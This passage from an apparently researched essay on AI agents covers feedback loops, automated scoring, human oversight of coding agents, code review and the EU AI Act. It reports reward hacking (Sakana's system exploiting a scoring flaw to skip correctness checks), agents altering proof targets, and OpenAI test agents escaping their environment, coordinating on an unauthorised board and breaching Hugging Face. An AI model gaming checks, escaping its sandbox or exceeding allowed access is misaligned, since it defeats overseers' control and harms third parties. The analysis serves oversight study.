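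In one of the paper's examples, an agent must add up a list of orders and report the total in US dollars. Every order is in euros, so the agent decides no conversion is needed and reports the total in euros, which fails the test. The labels show that the agent followed the instruction about rounding but not the one about dollars. A second agent reads the run, works out why it failed, and changes the Skill to require conversion even when all the orders share a currency. It also records what it expects the change to do. A fresh agent then attempts the task with the new Skill, and the process stops when the tests pass.

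Tan and colleagues tried this on 207 tasks from three sets, including the 87 that Li and colleagues used.

| Model and harness | No Skill | Own Skill, untested | Own Skill, revised |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 88 | 90 | 143 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 85 | 90 | 146 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenHands | 73 | 71 | 134 |

With no feedback, writing a Skill changed almost nothing. With a verdict after each attempt, the models solved 53 to 63 more tasks.

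Much of this gain comes from having several chances. Results vary from run to run, so an agent that tries up to six times and stops at the first pass will solve more tasks even if its Skill never improves. Tan and colleagues checked this by running the original Skill five more times on the 87 tasks. With the original Skill, GPT-5.5 solved 35 tasks on the first run and 48 at least once after the extra runs. With the revised Skills, it solved 59. More tries could account for 13 of the 24 extra tasks, and for a similar share with the other two models.

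They also froze the final Skills and ran each one three more times on the 52 tasks that GPT-5.5 had failed at the start. SkillPlumber had originally solved 24 of these tasks, and its Skills solved an average of 22 in the repeat runs. An earlier method, SkillRevise, had solved 17, but its Skills averaged only 7.3 in the repeat runs, compared with 7.0 for the original Skills. Most of SkillRevise's original successes were therefore luck, and an agent that recorded each pass as a lesson learned would have stored Skills that were hardly better than the ones they replaced.

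On the 87 tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 67.8% with Skills revised by SkillPlumber, compared with 66.5% in Li and colleagues' test with human-written Skills. This doesn't show that the revised Skills match the human-written ones, because the 66.5% is an average over single attempts, while SkillPlumber had up to six attempts at each task and used the results of the same tests that measured its success. Tan and colleagues compare this to debugging a program against its own tests, which is fair for a task that recurs in the same form. The experiment doesn't show whether a Skill revised on one month's payroll would work on the next month's.

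There is some evidence that the revised Skills also help models other than the one used to revise them. When Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek used the Skills that SkillPlumber had revised with GPT-5.5, they solved 17 and 18 of the 52 difficult tasks, about twice as many as with their own untested Skills. But the tasks were the same, so this result does not show whether the Skills help with other tasks.

This method depends more on the pass-or-fail verdict than on the labels. The system recovered 24 of the 52 tasks with the labels and 19 without them, but without a verdict it could not identify failed runs or determine when to stop. Much professional work, such as writing a strategy memo, has no automated test that can give this verdict.

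### Proofs and exact calculations

A proof checker can establish that a program meets a written specification for every possible input, whereas a test covers only some inputs. The checker therefore gives an agent the best feedback available, and the agent can keep retrying until its budget runs out.

*VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) sets up such a loop for Verus, a proof checker for Rust programs. The agent must write a proof that a piece of software meets its specification. If Verus reports errors, the agent tries again. The loop ends when Verus accepts the proof, after 20 attempts at a proof step, or after 20 minutes. No one has to read the failed attempts, because a rejected proof does no damage.

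Even if Verus never accepts an invalid proof, an agent could pass easily by changing the statement it has to prove, so a separate program checks that the agent has left the task unaltered. The designers also tell the agent not to cheat, and they keep existing proofs from the same project out of its environment so that it cannot copy them.

The specification can also be too weak. Suppose it requires a sorting program to return items in order but does not require them to be the same items the program was given. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it, and the proof would be valid. People still have to read the specification, but only once, and it is usually much shorter than the program and its proof.

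Mathematical searches can use the same kind of loop without a formal proof checker if a computer can calculate exactly how good each answer is. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, is the best-known example. A person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores any candidate. AlphaEvolve shows a language model some of the better candidates found so far, and the model proposes changes to the code. AlphaEvolve then runs the new version, scores it and stores it with the others, often repeating the cycle thousands of times.

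Most proposed changes make a program worse or break it, but this hardly matters because automatic scoring filters them out. AlphaEvolve found, for example, a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best general method, from 1969. Anyone can confirm the result by working through the algebra, without having to trust the model. People had made the important judgment beforehand, when they chose a problem whose answers a computer could score.

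### Scores that cover part of the work

Most useful scores are less exact. A program's speed or a model's accuracy on a sample of questions can guide an agent, but neither measures everything the agent's owner wants.

Strong agents can make good use of such scores. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), agents had to build AI systems, with tasks such as training a language model and setting up the software that runs one. Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat versions that people had built. The researchers read its logs to find out how. It took measurements before settling on a design, got a rough version of the whole process running early (in 44 minutes for its main training run), and then used a substitute score that tracked the final grade to guide its improvements. It also tested its software for correct results as well as speed.

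Opus also decided in advance how it would choose between versions, and made the choice using data it had set aside. This protected it from the common error of mistaking chance for improvement. If an agent tries 20 equally good versions, and chance moves each score by about 2 points either way, the best-looking version will appear about 3.7 points better than it really is. An agent that keeps picking the highest score will then report steady progress without making any. Testing on fresh data reveals the error, as the repeat runs did for SkillRevise.

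Some qualities, such as the appearance of a web page, have no natural score, but a person can create a rough one. An engineer at Anthropic did this with two agents. The first builds a page. The second opens it in a browser, tries it out, takes screenshots and grades it against written criteria, and the first uses the criticism to build the next version. The engineer gave the second agent examples with detailed grades so that its grades would match his or her own, and gave extra weight to originality because the pages had been too generic. The loop runs without a person, but its grading is based on one person's preferences, and nobody outside the project has shown that other people would like the resulting pages better.

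An agent can also get a full score and still do work that its owner would not want. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) gave models programs with a known small error and asked them to fix it. Many strong models fixed the error but also rewrote much of the code around it. GPT-5.5, with high reasoning, passed the tests on its first attempt 82.3% of the time, but its unnecessary changes were more than four times as large as those of Claude Opus 4.7. A loop that stops when the tests pass would accept all of these repairs. The extra changes may be harmless, but an engineer has to read them all to find out, which reduces the time saved by automation.

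A fault in the scoring does more damage, because the agent will keep whatever exploits it. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to write faster code for graphics chips. The system was meant to keep programs that ran quickly and produced correct results, and the company reported very large gains in speed. Outside programmers soon tried the code and found that some of the gains were false. Sakana AI then acknowledged that some of the code had exploited a flaw in the scoring program to avoid the check for correct results.

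The system kept the highest-scoring versions it tried, and a program that skips the work scores well because it runs very fast, so the system could arrive at one without anyone telling it to cheat. An implausibly large gain is therefore a good reason to stop a loop and have a person check the output. A developer can also test the scoring before the loop starts by submitting programs known to be wrong and seeing whether any pass.

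## What deployment records and the law show about oversight

Researchers decide how much supervision an agent gets in a trial, but people using agents at work decide for themselves, and many supervise differently once they gain experience or their workload grows. Most records of this come from software development, where developers can test code before releasing it. Supervision may differ in law or medicine, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it.

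### Who decides what in a coding session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished), and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run).

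The 70% figure may overstate how much people shaped the plans, because a transcript is better evidence of who made a decision than of who influenced it. In Anthropic's trial with 50 analysts, the analysts made the choices, but the agent's suggestion determined most of them.

Claude also rated each person's expertise in the task, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and who corrected whom, but not on their job title. An accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce counts as an expert. Claude typically took 12 actions in response to an expert's instruction and five in response to a novice's.

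A session counted as a verified success if a model classified the person's goal as achieved and the transcript contained at least one concrete sign of it, such as passing tests, saved code changes or the person's explicit confirmation. A session "hit trouble" if it contained clear evidence of failure, such as an error or a frustrated user. The table compares sessions by people with similar jobs, matched on kind of work, estimated value, month and subject.

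| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate or above |
|---|---:|---:|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after hitting trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned after hitting trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels. Knowing how to program mattered less than knowing the subject. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

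The link between expertise and success is plausible, but both were rated from the same transcripts. If Claude misunderstands a request and the person struggles to correct it, the person may look like a novice because the session went badly. Work also counted as "verified" if it passed its tests or pleased its user, and neither guarantees that it was correct. Some of the professionals that Ma and colleagues watched were pleased with models that had no predictive value.

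Anthropic used its own model to measure its own product, and it couldn't see whether anyone later used the code. It also left out sessions in which Claude runs without a person at the keyboard, which make up a substantial share of the activity and probably get the least supervision.

### From approving steps to interrupting them

By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can set it to approve all actions automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions.

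In Baum and Laux's terms, these users are replacing a "gate" with a "switch". Anthropic sees the extra interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, which may be partly right. But supplying missing context or correcting Claude, the most common reason for interrupting, accounted for only 32% of interruptions. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some people wanted to take the next step themselves. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input.

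An interruption rate also doesn't measure the share of mistakes users catch. If 20% of turns contained a serious mistake, a user who interrupted 9% of turns would miss more than half of the mistakes, even if every interruption was justified. Nobody knows how many turns needed an interruption, so the figures are consistent with both careful supervision and the approval fatigue that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe.

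Among businesses that build their own agents on Claude, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. One reason for the drop is that complex tasks have more steps, so approving each one becomes impractical. Overall, a person appeared to be involved in 73% of nearly a million tool calls. The true figure is probably lower, because the model that classified the calls sometimes marked a person as involved when no one was. However, some businesses may also review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, but that is about 8,000 actions.

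Claude also defers to users by stopping to ask questions, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. In 35% of its stops, Claude offered the user a choice between approaches, which is the kind of decision where the analysts were easiest to steer. It asked for approval for an action in 11%.

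People still step in often on longer tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looked at tasks that the company's researchers gave to agents over six months. Of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half involved at least one human intervention. Some of those interventions may have been unnecessary, so the share that would have failed without help could be lower. The figure also leaves out tasks that failed despite help. OpenAI concludes that its agents need significant steering, especially on complex work.

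People have less time for that steering than they did. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of human time. If its researchers did nothing but supervise, they could give each hour of an agent's work about 19 minutes of attention.

### What supervising an agent involves

Usage logs can't show why people check some things and skip others. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee coding agents. They found four kinds of oversight work, two of which happen before the agent starts.

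The first is setting limits. Developers write standing instructions about a project, forbid certain code libraries, or list things the agent must never delete. Some spent a lot of time on this, while others kept the default settings and didn't know what they could change.

Second, developers draft a plan with the agent, question its choices and sometimes write the hardest few lines of code themselves. They also split the work into small pieces that they can test separately. One developer said he learned to do this after an agent made an important technical decision, forgot it hours later and made a different one, leaving a project whose parts didn't fit together.

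The third is watching the agent work, which few of the developers did. Their tasks were small and finished quickly, so waiting was easier. When they did watch, they looked for rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Two said that redirecting an agent mid-task was unreliable, and one of them preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

The last is reviewing the result, which the developers discussed most. Reading an agent's code is slow because the reader didn't write it. One developer spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to change something as small as a font size. If the agent fixes one problem, the developer has to read everything again, because the fix may have changed other parts.

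To cope, the developers had adopted four shortcuts.

| Shortcut | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Read the agent's plan instead of its code | The agent departs from the plan |
| Treat passing tests as proof that the code is right | The tests leave out a case |
| Skim the code, the summary or the agent's reasoning | The error is small, or the summary omits it |
| Trust the agent in an unfamiliar area | The agent is wrong and the reviewer can't tell |

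Dhanorkar and colleagues call these necessary adaptations, since nobody could read everything the agents produce. Relying on tests is the most defensible of them, as long as a person has checked the tests. One developer argued that people could stop reading the code if they took full responsibility for the test cases. Skipping the code would be safer with a proof checker than with ordinary tests.

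Trusting an agent in an unfamiliar area is the riskiest shortcut, because people take it when they are least able to review the work. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He read every line but said he was no judge of Go. Another developer gave the same request to two agents and trusted the answer more when they agreed, but agreement helps only if the agents make different mistakes.

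Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and agents now take on longer tasks, so skipping the third kind of work may be harder to justify than it was then. The interviews can't show how many errors developers missed by taking each shortcut.

### Review when output doubles

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured what happened to review across a mid-sized software firm. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests per engineer, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code that colleagues can review before it joins the shared version.

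He and colleagues had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times the earlier level. AI probably caused only part of this increase. When the researchers compared each developer with coworkers in the same month, they attributed a rise of about 1.46 times to AI. The pull requests also got larger, so developers had not met the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

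The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

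The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, so the number that drew a written comment from a human reviewer rose by about two thirds even though their share fell. The number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold, as their share grew from 11% to 32%. The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. The records don't show whether a reviewer who approved a pull request without comment had read it carefully or only clicked a button.

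The records show no clear drop in code quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to fix a bug than to add a feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. This is weak evidence that the missing reviews were unnecessary, because some faults take months to appear and code that works today may be hard to maintain. The AI reviewers may also have caught what people would have caught, or the human reviews may never have caught much. The records are not enough to tell which of these explanations apply.

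They do show that the merged count alone is a poor measure of success, since it included the extra output but not the loss of human review. The firm had many new code projects and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so He and colleagues consider its gain in output close to the most that other companies should expect.

Reviewers do not seem to neglect code just because AI wrote it. At the same firm, AI-written pull requests were as likely as others to get a human review, after adjusting for author, month and size. They drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to approve after the first human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found something similar in public AI projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI pull requests was typically 8.1 points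 lower, but the gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally.

The gap therefore came from a few very productive people. Among those who ran fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before they had agents, so agents alone don't explain the low figure. To protect review, a company could limit how many unreviewed changes one person may have, which would target the problem better than a rule for all AI-written code.

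*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests made by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code, whose work one would expect to need the most checking, went through faster and with less scrutiny than even those from core members.

Automated review also creates work for people. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 89% of developers said they check whether AI comments on pull requests are valid. Between 13% and 23% had AI generate review comments autonomously. If an AI tool comments on most changes and people must confirm its comments, it saves reviewing time only when confirming a comment is quicker than finding the fault.

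### An attack that nobody stopped in time

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR found that roughly 700 agents took part over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. They were working out how to get past a common test of hacking ability, so this was another case of agents pursuing a score in a way its designers did not intend.

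The agents reached Hugging Face's internal infrastructure. Schneier (2026) reports in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, which seemed to contain challenges and solutions from hacking tests. The agents also read some operational records of searches. The damage was limited, but not because anyone was supervising the agents.

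CyberScoop's security news article *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour behind the attack emerged in OpenAI's research environment in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, according to its technical report. OpenAI found out when it asked for the credentials its agents had used to be revoked and learned that they already had been, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

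People could not have supervised these agents by reading along. One person spending ten seconds on each of the 70,000 messages and files would have needed more than 190 hours, and the attack lasted only six days (144 hours). Supervision at this speed requires automatic limits and alarms, and someone who acts on the alarms. No one acted on them in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI's staff were on the loop, meaning they could stop the agents, but this was of little use because they didn't realise they needed to.

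On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service that ran the agents' training environments and later restored it with tighter restrictions. OpenAI also paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. It expanded its monitoring and began requiring stronger evidence of safe behaviour throughout training.

On 7 August it added restrictions for one model, Astra, after early signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power used for models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. The restriction changed which models the researchers trained much more than how much training they did. That is a reasonable result for a rule about one dangerous model, but would be a poor one if the rule were meant to slow the work down.

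The research firms METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's request. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. The account of the missed warnings in earlier weeks therefore depends on OpenAI's own investigation.

### What the law requires of the person

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, notice when something goes wrong, override an output and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to trust the system too much. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary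 competence, training and authority.

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The Act requires a competent person, so someone who merely sits in front of the screen would not satisfy it. But competence here means training and opportunity, and Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch and no minimum time per case. An organisation could train its staff, give them the power to override the system, and then hand them so many cases that they approve everything. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect this kind of tension, because the Act requires people who can detect anomalies, while developers are under pressure to work quickly and take shortcuts.

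For most high-risk systems, Article 14 requires that people be able to stop the system, but lets the organisation decide whether someone must approve its outputs before they are used. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each reviewer catches 60% of wrong matches and their errors are independent, together they catch 84%, but the second reviewer adds nothing if both miss the same ones.

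Anthropic argues against laws that would require a person to approve every action. It says that experienced users move away from approving each action, and that the requirement would create friction without necessarily making anything safer. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from a lighter rule. Its records show only what users prefer, because it didn't compare the errors that got through under each method of oversight. But the pull requests support its scepticism about compulsory approval. At the company studied by He and colleagues, about half of the pull requests had a human approval with no comment, and these would all satisfy a law that required only a person's approval.

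A rule could require organisations to show that their reviewers are competent by measuring the share of errors their reviewers catch, for example by planting errors, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest. The same measurement could determine when reviewers move from checking every decision to checking a sample, and eventually only the doubtful cases.

The threshold for each stage has to allow for errors the reviewer misses. Suppose a payroll agent makes 250 changes and the clerk reviewing them finds no errors. If the clerk catches every error, the company can be 95% confident that the agent's error rate is below about 1.2%. If he catches only 60%, the company can be equally confident only that the rate is below about 2%. This clerk would need to review about 2,500 changes without finding an error to establish, with the same confidence, that the rate is below 0.2%. The count would restart if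 the company changed the model, tool or harness.
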